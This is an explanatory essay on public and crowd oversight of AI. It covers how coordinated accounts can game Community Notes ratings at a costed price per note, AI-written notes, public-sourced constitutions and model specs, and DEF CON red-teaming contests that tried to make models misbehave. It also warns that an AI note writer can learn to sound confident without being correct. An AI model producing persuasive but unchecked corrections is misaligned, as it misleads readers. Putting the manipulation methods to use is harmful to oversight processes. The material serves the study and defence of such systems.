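Many helpful notes went unpublished even when raters were honest. In the simplest version of the test, with no polarisation, the share was 30% to 40%. In a smaller test where everyone rated every note, it was 1.3%. Much of the loss probably comes from having too few ratings, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

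The practical risk is smaller than these percentages suggest. Five per cent of X's raters would be 65,000 people, more than most campaigns could recruit. The simulation also assumes that dishonest raters can recognise good notes and, in the main results, that they mark them down whenever they can.

Nudo and colleagues found that a fifth of X's raters supply about four-fifths of the ratings, and that the most active raters are also the most partisan. When the researchers deleted the ratings of the ten most active people and reran the algorithm, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) no longer qualified for publication. This shows how much depends on a few volunteers, but it doesn't prove that those ten people had distorted anything. The algorithm requires a certain number of ratings, so deleting fair ones would also hide some notes.

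A small group can also concentrate on a few posts. Elon Musk, X's owner, said in February 2025 that Community Notes were "being gamed" (Indicator, 2025). The best-documented case comes from a later investigation by Indicator, a publication about online deception. During the 2024 British election, five accounts tried to remove notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others linked to the Conservative Party. They marked down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts and often wrote that no note was necessary, sometimes in identical words. An unusually high share of the notes then disappeared.

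Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts, and some of the accounts' objections were correct. Neither the party nor X answered Indicator's questions. The Federalist (2024), a conservative American outlet, alleged that a user of the Harris campaign's chat server had urged volunteers to block notes they didn't like. If true, this would be evidence that someone intended to suppress notes, but not that anyone succeeded.

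### Faking agreement

The opposite attack is to get a bad note published. The algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so somebody who controls several accounts can give them different rating histories and then have them all rate the same note highly. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), from Stanford and X, studied this in *Gaming Consensus*. Several of them work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but also have an interest in its reputation.

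Researchers ran simulations on X's real data without touching the live site. In one, 100 invented accounts passed as people from across most of the political range. The researchers then calculated how many strategic ratings it would take to lift recent notes over the 0.40 threshold. Fewer than ten would have been enough for up to 10.7% of notes that scored below the median and up to 31.6% of all notes below the threshold, but for none of the notes that scored low enough to count as "Not Helpful". Feigned agreement can therefore promote a mediocre note much more easily than a very low-scoring one.

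Ten ratings is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of votes needed to rig an AI leaderboard. Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at $30.50 per note, for ten prepaid phone plans at $3 each and 50 cents of labour. The phone plans are most of the cost, much as replacement accounts are for cheats in paid data work. An attacker could lower the cost per note by reusing the accounts, but this would make the group easier to notice. New accounts also have to wait six months before joining.

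The estimate leaves out most of X's other safeguards and what happens after publication. A note that appears under a popular post attracts new raters, who may vote it down. The $30.50 is therefore closer to the cost of getting a false note past the formula than the cost of keeping it on X.

### Publishing by precedent

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, also complained mainly about slow publication and vulnerability to manipulation. According to Laprevotte, the board concluded in March 2026 that these problems meant Meta's system was not ready to expand to more countries.

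In November 2026 Laprevotte proposed a rule that would publish more notes by comparing them with past decisions. A note would appear if its ratings were at least as strong as those of five notes that X had already published. The comparison would cover eight measures, including how much support and opposition the note received from each camp. The note would also have to still qualify after adding one hypothetical rating that opposed it as strongly as possible.

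Laprevotte replayed this rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. Notes published under both systems would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner, which is useful but small compared with a typical delay of 15 hours.

Laprevotte judged quality using ratings from people X had picked at random. These raters found the added notes helpful 86% of the time, about the same as for notes that only X had published, but less than the 91% for all of X's published notes. About a third of the notes that the rule published early would no longer have qualified once all the ratings were in.

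The rule would make suppression harder and promotion easier. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 5.6% of its targets, down from 24.4% under X's present system. Five accounts could promote 17.7% of theirs, up from 4.0%. This trade-off is hard to avoid because requiring less evidence helps everyone who wants to publish a note, honest or not. A missing note leaves a false post unanswered, and a false note puts an official-looking correction under a true post. Which error matters more depends on the subject.

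### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, although only people can rate them. The number of notes shown each day has since risen by 86%. X's own system, called the Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. Its notes received only 22% of ratings, because the system tries to predict which notes will succeed and withdraws those that are doing badly.

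The AI-written notes seem to be good. Two MIT researchers built their own AI writer for *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Left-wing, right-wing and centrist raters all gave the AI notes better ratings on average, with an advantage of about ten percentage points among centrists.

Even so, X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came after the human ones and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51). When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

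The volunteers' job is changing from writing corrections to approving them. On 42% of the posts with a published note in June, no human had proposed a note. X started Community Notes largely to stop deciding for itself what was misleading, but DiResta and colleagues found that six accounts run by X wrote 55% of the notes shown in September 2026. Miller and colleagues reply that X's AI, the Community Writer, uses the same public interface and faces the same limits as other people's AI note writers, and that users still decide which notes appear.

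Both points are fair. Raters can still block notes, but X's software now strongly influences which posts and arguments they see. Competing with it is expensive. The Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes in June to get roughly 3,600 published. DiResta, who built an independent AI writer for the midterms, reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that outsiders must pay for access to X's posts and that many official election websites block bots.

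Even before this, not all the human contributors were ordinary members of the public volunteering their opinions. Indicator traced the most active one to Web3 Antivirus, a security start-up that automatically posts notes about cryptocurrency scams, though these notes may well be useful.

X also trains its AI on what raters have found helpful, much as a chatbot developer trains on preference comparisons. The bridging formula doesn't protect against mistakes that both camps share. If people on the left and the right both trust a confident tone and a respectable-looking link, a model can learn to supply those whether or not the note is correct. Ratings alone can't reveal this, so somebody has to keep checking published notes against the facts, as was done in the vaccine study.

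### Defences outside the formula

X has added several safeguards to the basic score, and Selvam and colleagues describe the main ones.

| Defence | What it rests on | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting support that a shared viewpoint explains | The algorithm | One camp publishing its own notes |
| Requiring at least four helpful ratings from each side | The algorithm | One camp publishing its own notes |
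| Recalculating without the most active 0.1% of raters | Rater history | A few busy accounts publishing notes |
| Looking for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings | Rater history | False promotion and suppression |
| Recalculating with ratings that X asked people to give | X's choice of raters | Feigned agreement |
| Requiring a verified phone number and an older account | Identity checks | Large numbers of fake accounts |
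| Suspending accounts that coordinate | X's rules and staff | False promotion and suppression |

Unlike Arena's formula, the algorithm by itself handles sincere partisans well. But it can't determine whether an account's history is sincere, or whether ten accounts belong to ten people. Requiring support from both sides does almost nothing against feigned agreement, because the fake accounts are already on both sides.

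The most promising addition is to request ratings from people X chooses, which X began doing as a result of the Stanford collaboration. Attackers can't control whom X asks, so if it asked 1% of raters, they would need about a hundred times as many accounts to have the same influence. That would raise the estimated cost from about $30 to $3,000 per note, though this increase is calculated and hasn't been measured. Honest volunteers don't have to hand over any more personal data.

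Most of these safeguards make notes harder to publish, so they do little to protect a good note from a group trying to suppress it. Finding such a group requires rater histories and people willing to investigate them. Indicator could expose the five British accounts because X publishes its ratings, though the same data also helps attackers study the system. Outsiders can't make the same check on Meta.

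## What do existing attempts at public oversight of AI show?

Suppose a chatbot helps an adult plan a five-day fast, with a few warnings. The developer asks 1,000 people whether the answer is harmful, and 600 say yes. What it should do next depends on why it asked. Coyne's three roles for raters, who may extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence or hold authority, call for different panels and different uses of the same 600 votes. The evidence can concern either medical facts or the community's views, which makes four cases:

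| | Extending the designers' judgement | Evidence about facts | Evidence about the community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should judge | People who tend to agree with the designers | Doctors and dietitians | A representative sample | A random, representative group |
| What dissent means | Somebody misread company policy | Somebody is probably wrong about the risk | The community is divided | Some members lost the vote |
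| How to combine answers | Usually by majority | Usually by majority | Report the share, here 60% | Majority rule is the usual default, but needs a moral defence |
| Gold questions | Yes, with the designers' answers | Yes, where doctors agree | No | No |

If the raters are standing in for the designers, the company can overrule all 600. If it wants to know whether the fast is medically dangerous, a few dozen doctors would tell it more than the raters can. If the group has authority, the 600 votes count even when the company disagrees, provided that the group's idea of harm is reasonable. In that case, a gold question would remove members for their opinions, although the organiser could still check that they had read the answer.

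Instructions rarely make clear whether raters should apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could refer to any of the three. Coyne suspects this confusion partly explains why raters agree so little. A developer could test this by giving matched groups of raters the same answers but different questions, such as "Does this break company policy?" and "Should the system be able to say this?"

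Coyne recommends choosing a role for each kind of question. Experts would check a drug dose, the community would say whether song lyrics are offensive, and the company would set the chatbot's tone. A representative group would decide whether the chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. The last suggestion is the hardest to accept because it would let a majority withhold a true answer.

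### Can a company's paid raters have authority over it?

One objection is that raters can't have any authority over a company that writes the questions, pays them and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that organisations often create bodies that have power over them, as when a government sets up an independent agency. A company could design a process and then stay out of it.

The reply deals well with pay, since courts pay jurors and few people think this makes the verdict the judge's. Dismissal is a bigger problem. English jurors became properly independent only after Bushell's Case established in 1670 that judges couldn't punish them for their verdicts. A rater whose account a vendor can suspend without explanation is more like a juror before that ruling. For a panel to have authority, the company would have to give up in advance the power to remove members for their opinions or discard results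 it dislikes.

Coyne also argues that a company can't claim its raters represent the public if it picks them for agreeing with its staff, trains them on its own worked examples and overrules them when they stray. Such a claim would make the public seem to share responsibility for harmful answers even though the company kept control, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

### A constitution written by the public

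Constitutional AI is a training method in which an AI model, instead of a human rater, compares answers according to written principles. Anthropic normally chooses the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried having members of the public write the principles.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, though it couldn't match them by race. The researchers screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252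 votes, or about 38 votes per person.

Moderation left 275 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, insults and nonsense, but also requests that they thought this kind of training couldn't meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

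The cut-off was set at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72 and just misses the cut-off. A statement with 95% support in the larger group but only 50% in the smaller one scores 0.475, even though nearly 80% of all participants agree with it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers this approach more democratic than Anthropic's usual one but objects that it is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection by requiring support in both groups, much as bridging algorithms do, but it doesn't protect a minority spread across the two. If disabled people make up a tenth of each group and all oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 0.81 and is included.

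Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one standard. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The public model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, and the two models performed about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Raters from Surge AI, who earned at least $15.50 an hour, found no clear difference in helpfulness and slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, by 22 points, equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons.

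These results show that public principles can produce a usable model. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the difference in bias could be due to chance.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* claims that its method increases representation, accountability and transparency. The transparency claim is well supported, since the team published the votes and calculations. The case for accountability is weaker, because nothing obliged Anthropic to use the result. Anthropic did adopt one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, in the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024.

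### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI". OpenAI said at the start that the experiments wouldn't be binding. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and the winners tried methods such as AI-assisted group discussions and online votes. In a January 2024 review, OpenAI reported that participants' views could change from day to day and that it was hard to recruit people with little access to technology.

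The company then began asking people about its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Early pilots with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. A fuller exercise followed in August 2025, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains how it worked:

1. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive topics.
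2. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices.
3. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.
4. Researchers and AI models looked for disagreements between the two rankings and drafted changes to the document.
5. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted, postponed or rejected the changes.

Participants agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI cautions that the model may have agreed with participants partly because it had already learned from human preferences. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

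According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), participants supported allowing tailored political content and erotica, but OpenAI rejected the political content and postponed the erotica. OpenAI had a serious argument for caution on political content, because participants considered each prompt in isolation, and a message that looks harmless on its own could be dangerous if a campaign sent a million versions of it. But OpenAI could have put that argument to the participants and asked them again. It also never asked them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

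This exercise gave OpenAI evidence about people's preferences, and the company decided how to use it. OpenAI published the data, so outsiders can compare what participants wanted with what the company adopted. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such mechanisms as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", which is a large claim for a survey whose results the company can reject.

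In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears about AI, and 64% feared that it would cause job losses (Anthropic, 2026). A sample this large measures public opinion much more precisely than a sample of 1,000, but a developer can't use a general fear of job losses to decide which of four answers its chatbot should give.

### Inviting the public to break the models

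Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave so that its developer can find the weakness first. In August 2023, a contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, opened this work to any attendee. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reported that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on a platform built by Scale AI. Mislove's White House account, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), called it the first public event of its kind.

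Contestants earned points for completing set challenges, such as getting a model to claim to be a licensed therapist. The organisers flew in 220 students from 18 states to broaden participation beyond the usual conference crowd. The winner, a Stanford student, entered five times, according to The New York Times. Entering repeatedly would be cheating in a public vote, but it hardly matters in red teaming because each finding can be checked individually.

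According to CyberScoop, the contest exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems, but its effect on the developers' decisions is much harder to trace. The organisers published their final report the following year, when the leading developers already had newer models. OODA Loop summarised the report in *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

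In 2024, a second contest connected findings to decisions more directly. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that participants looked for flaws missing from the model card, the document that describes what a model can and should do. Sean McGregor and colleagues later reported that 495 people took part. Representatives of the Allen Institute for AI, which developed the model, judged the reports and paid for those that showed a need to change the documentation. The developer still made the decisions, but participants could see whether a report had led to one.

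### Where the public gets a say

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 projects and records the stages at which people could influence an AI system. Many projects covered several stages. The public helped define the problem in 85 projects, took part in governance in 72 and helped evaluate the system in 57. It was involved in training the model in only 16 and in other model development in nine.

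The catalogue isn't exhaustive. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and 71 of the projects are from four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya). It also includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so it can't be used to estimate how often projects invite participation without giving people any influence.

Some of the best evidence on public involvement in training comes from Montreal. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes how 30 community organisations spent two years helping to create 37,710 comparisons of pictures of public spaces. The comparisons covered six criteria, drawn from 634 ideas the communities had put forward. Mushkani used the comparisons to train an image generator, then asked residents to compare its pictures with the original model's. The residents preferred the trained model in 700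 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100.

Residents who had a preference clearly favoured the trained model, but more than half the judgements favoured neither. A developer could easily leave those out and report a 70% success rate. Mushkani sensibly treats the neutral judgements as a sign that people need to discuss the question further.

### When institutions listen but don't act

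Public agencies have consulted people about algorithms for longer than most AI companies have. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines 22 documents about three American cases. It argues that institutions record comments that fit their existing categories and lose more awkward ones, particularly demands not to use a system at all, a pattern it calls the "legibility trap".

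Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county called community engagement "a priority" and listed six project meetings. Its evaluation named officials, service providers, advocacy groups and similar participants. Families whose data the algorithm would score don't appear as participants in any of the documents.

Detroit's police acquired facial recognition in 2017 without public input. Campaigners later spoke against it at council hearings, where one resident objected that a majority-Black city was using a racially biased technology that mostly white cities were banning. The council extended the contract in 2020. It then passed a law requiring a hearing and a vote before the police could deploy new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, which the police define.

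Oakland, California, gave the public more power. Its council can approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of an independent privacy commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that made this possible:

- The law allowed a binding refusal before any particular consultation began.
- The reviewing body was independent of the police.
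- The institution had to justify the technology.
- The duty to report continued every year.

But the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the city had withheld documents they had asked for.

The study shows well what official records leave out, but three chosen cases can't establish that every consultation goes this way. Losing a vote also doesn't prove that objectors were ignored, since Detroit's council may have heard them and decided that helping victims of crime mattered more. Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong by a case in which good participatory design gave a community real control over a public AI system without outside legal authority. They found none in the literature they reviewed.

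Anthropic and OpenAI each gathered useful public input, but their schemes look weak by Oakland's standard because neither company gave participants the power to block anything.

### A ledger of who changed what

Better records might at least make it obvious when an institution ignores people. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger" that links each contribution to a change in the AI system. For example, if residents complained that a planning tool draws streets without wheelchair ramps, the ledger would number the complaint, link it to the change that developers made in response, and attach a test, such as generating 100 streets and counting the ramps. Developers would rerun the test on every new version.

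To give the record practical effect, Mushkani also proposes "capability vouchers", which would let authorised community representatives pause a feature or set conditions on its use. "Participation credits" would keep paying people while the tests they contributed remained useful, though Mushkani recognises that payments could encourage gaming.

This is still a proposal. Mushkani based it on documents from four urban projects and checked that sample records fitted the data format, but hasn't shown that it changes an institution's behaviour. Pandey and Saxena's argument suggests that a ledger would probably work well for complaints about ramps but poorly for objections to the city using the tool at all. The vouchers could help with this, but only where an institution has agreed to obey them.

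### A worked example: who gets a seat?

A hypothetical public body recruits 1,000 people to judge whether an AI system behaved acceptably in a series of cases. Each member works two hours a month for a year at $25 an hour, earning $600. A company with a stake in the results wants to control 100 of the seats. Those seats would let it reverse any verdict supported by up to about 55% of the other members.

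The cost depends heavily on how people get onto the panel. The table below assumes that a fake or rented account costs $70, which was one seller's first asking price for an Outlier account, and that any lottery has 20,000 honest applicants.

| | Open enrolment, first come first served | Open enrolment, then a lottery | Random draw from the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company needs | 100 accounts | About 2,220 accounts | 100 members who will take a bribe |
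| Cost | $7,000 | About $155,000 | $60,000, if each wants a year's panel pay |
| Panel pay it could collect | $60,000 | About $60,000 | None |
| Main obstacle | Identity checks | Identity checks | Keeping the bribes secret |

With first-come enrolment, the company would profit from capturing the seats. The price of accounts is very uncertain, since the seller never delivered and a large order might push the price up. But if the panel asked only for a phone number, at about $3 each, the two account costs would fall to $300 and about $6,700.

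Bribing randomly chosen members would be very hard to hide, even though it looks affordable. If one in ten people would report a bribe offer, the chance that 100 offers all stay secret is about 0.003%. An attacker would do better to corrupt whoever runs the draw, so an outside auditor should be able to check the draw.

Refusals are a more ordinary weakness of random selection. Suppose the organiser writes to 20,000 people, of whom 1,000 are keen supporters of the company. If 10% of the supporters and 5% of the others accept, supporters fill 100 of about 1,050 places, nearly a tenth of the panel, without the company breaking any rule. Good pay and repeated invitations would help by persuading more people with no strong opinion to accept.

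Random selection doesn't stop members from pasting the cases into a chatbot. Published estimates of how many people do this range from about 6% in short surveys to a third in tedious writing tasks, and no one knows the rate for a panel like this. Suppose 60% of members would call an answer harmful, as with the fasting plan, but the chatbot they consult always calls it harmless. If 8% of them copy the chatbot, the recorded share falls to 55%. If 25% do, it falls to 45% and the verdict flips. Copying could therefore distort the results more than the company's hundred seats.

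Open enrolment probably makes this worse, because someone running ten accounts has ten times as much work to automate. Requiring written reasons would also make chatbots more tempting, whereas they save almost no time on a simple rating. Supervised sessions would be the most reliable protection, but they would cost more and exclude some people.

Open enrolment also intrudes more on privacy. After a random draw, the organiser already has a name and address and needs to confirm only once that the right person replied. With open enrolment, it must also check whether one person has several accounts, which is why vendors began using repeated face scans and device tracking. In both cases, the organiser should protect users' privacy by showing panel members only invented conversations or real ones whose users have agreed.

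Paying members would cost $600,000 a year, plus perhaps $40,000 for invitations. That is less than the $1 million OpenAI spent on its ten grants. Leaving members unpaid would save money but favour people with spare time or a cause to promote. Pay should depend on attendance and never on agreeing with the majority.

Open enrolment is still better for red-teaming, because the organiser can check each finding and more entrants find more flaws. Participants in a vote are better chosen by random draw, because the result depends on who takes part.

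### Legitimacy or cheap cover?

The case for public oversight is partly about fairness. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI increasingly affects who gets a loan, a job or a university place, so the people affected should help set its goals and limits. They also argue that communities know things designers don't. The public constitution is a small example of this. Its participants stressed access for disabled people more than Anthropic had, and Anthropic later adopted a principle on it.

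Mushkani and colleagues also warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part but gives them no real power. They place schemes run by private companies on the second-lowest of four levels of public control. Critics can reasonably add that an AI company can survey 1,000 people for very little money, then describe its rules as shaped by the public while keeping every decision for itself.

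Another objection is that lay people can't judge much of what matters. In *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), 24 people explored two AI bills that were new to them, with help from an AI system that cited its sources. When asked what they would change, most raised practical questions that would be good for a legislature to hear, such as what a bill covered and who would enforce it. But they rarely opened the cited passages, and treated the presence of a citation as a sign that the answer was sound.

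The study was small, but its result fits how raters respond to confident chatbot answers. A lay panel asked whether an AI agent's code is secure would probably judge the explanation rather than the code. It could do much better at judging whether the agent should have been allowed to act without asking its user. For technical questions, a panel could hear experts for each side, as juries do, though it couldn't hear many such cases in two hours a month.

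A company that wants to can more easily answer the charge that a panel is just convenient cover. Before the panel meets, the company can publish which decisions it will accept, which it may overrule and how soon it must explain itself. Ignoring the result would then have visible consequences for the company.
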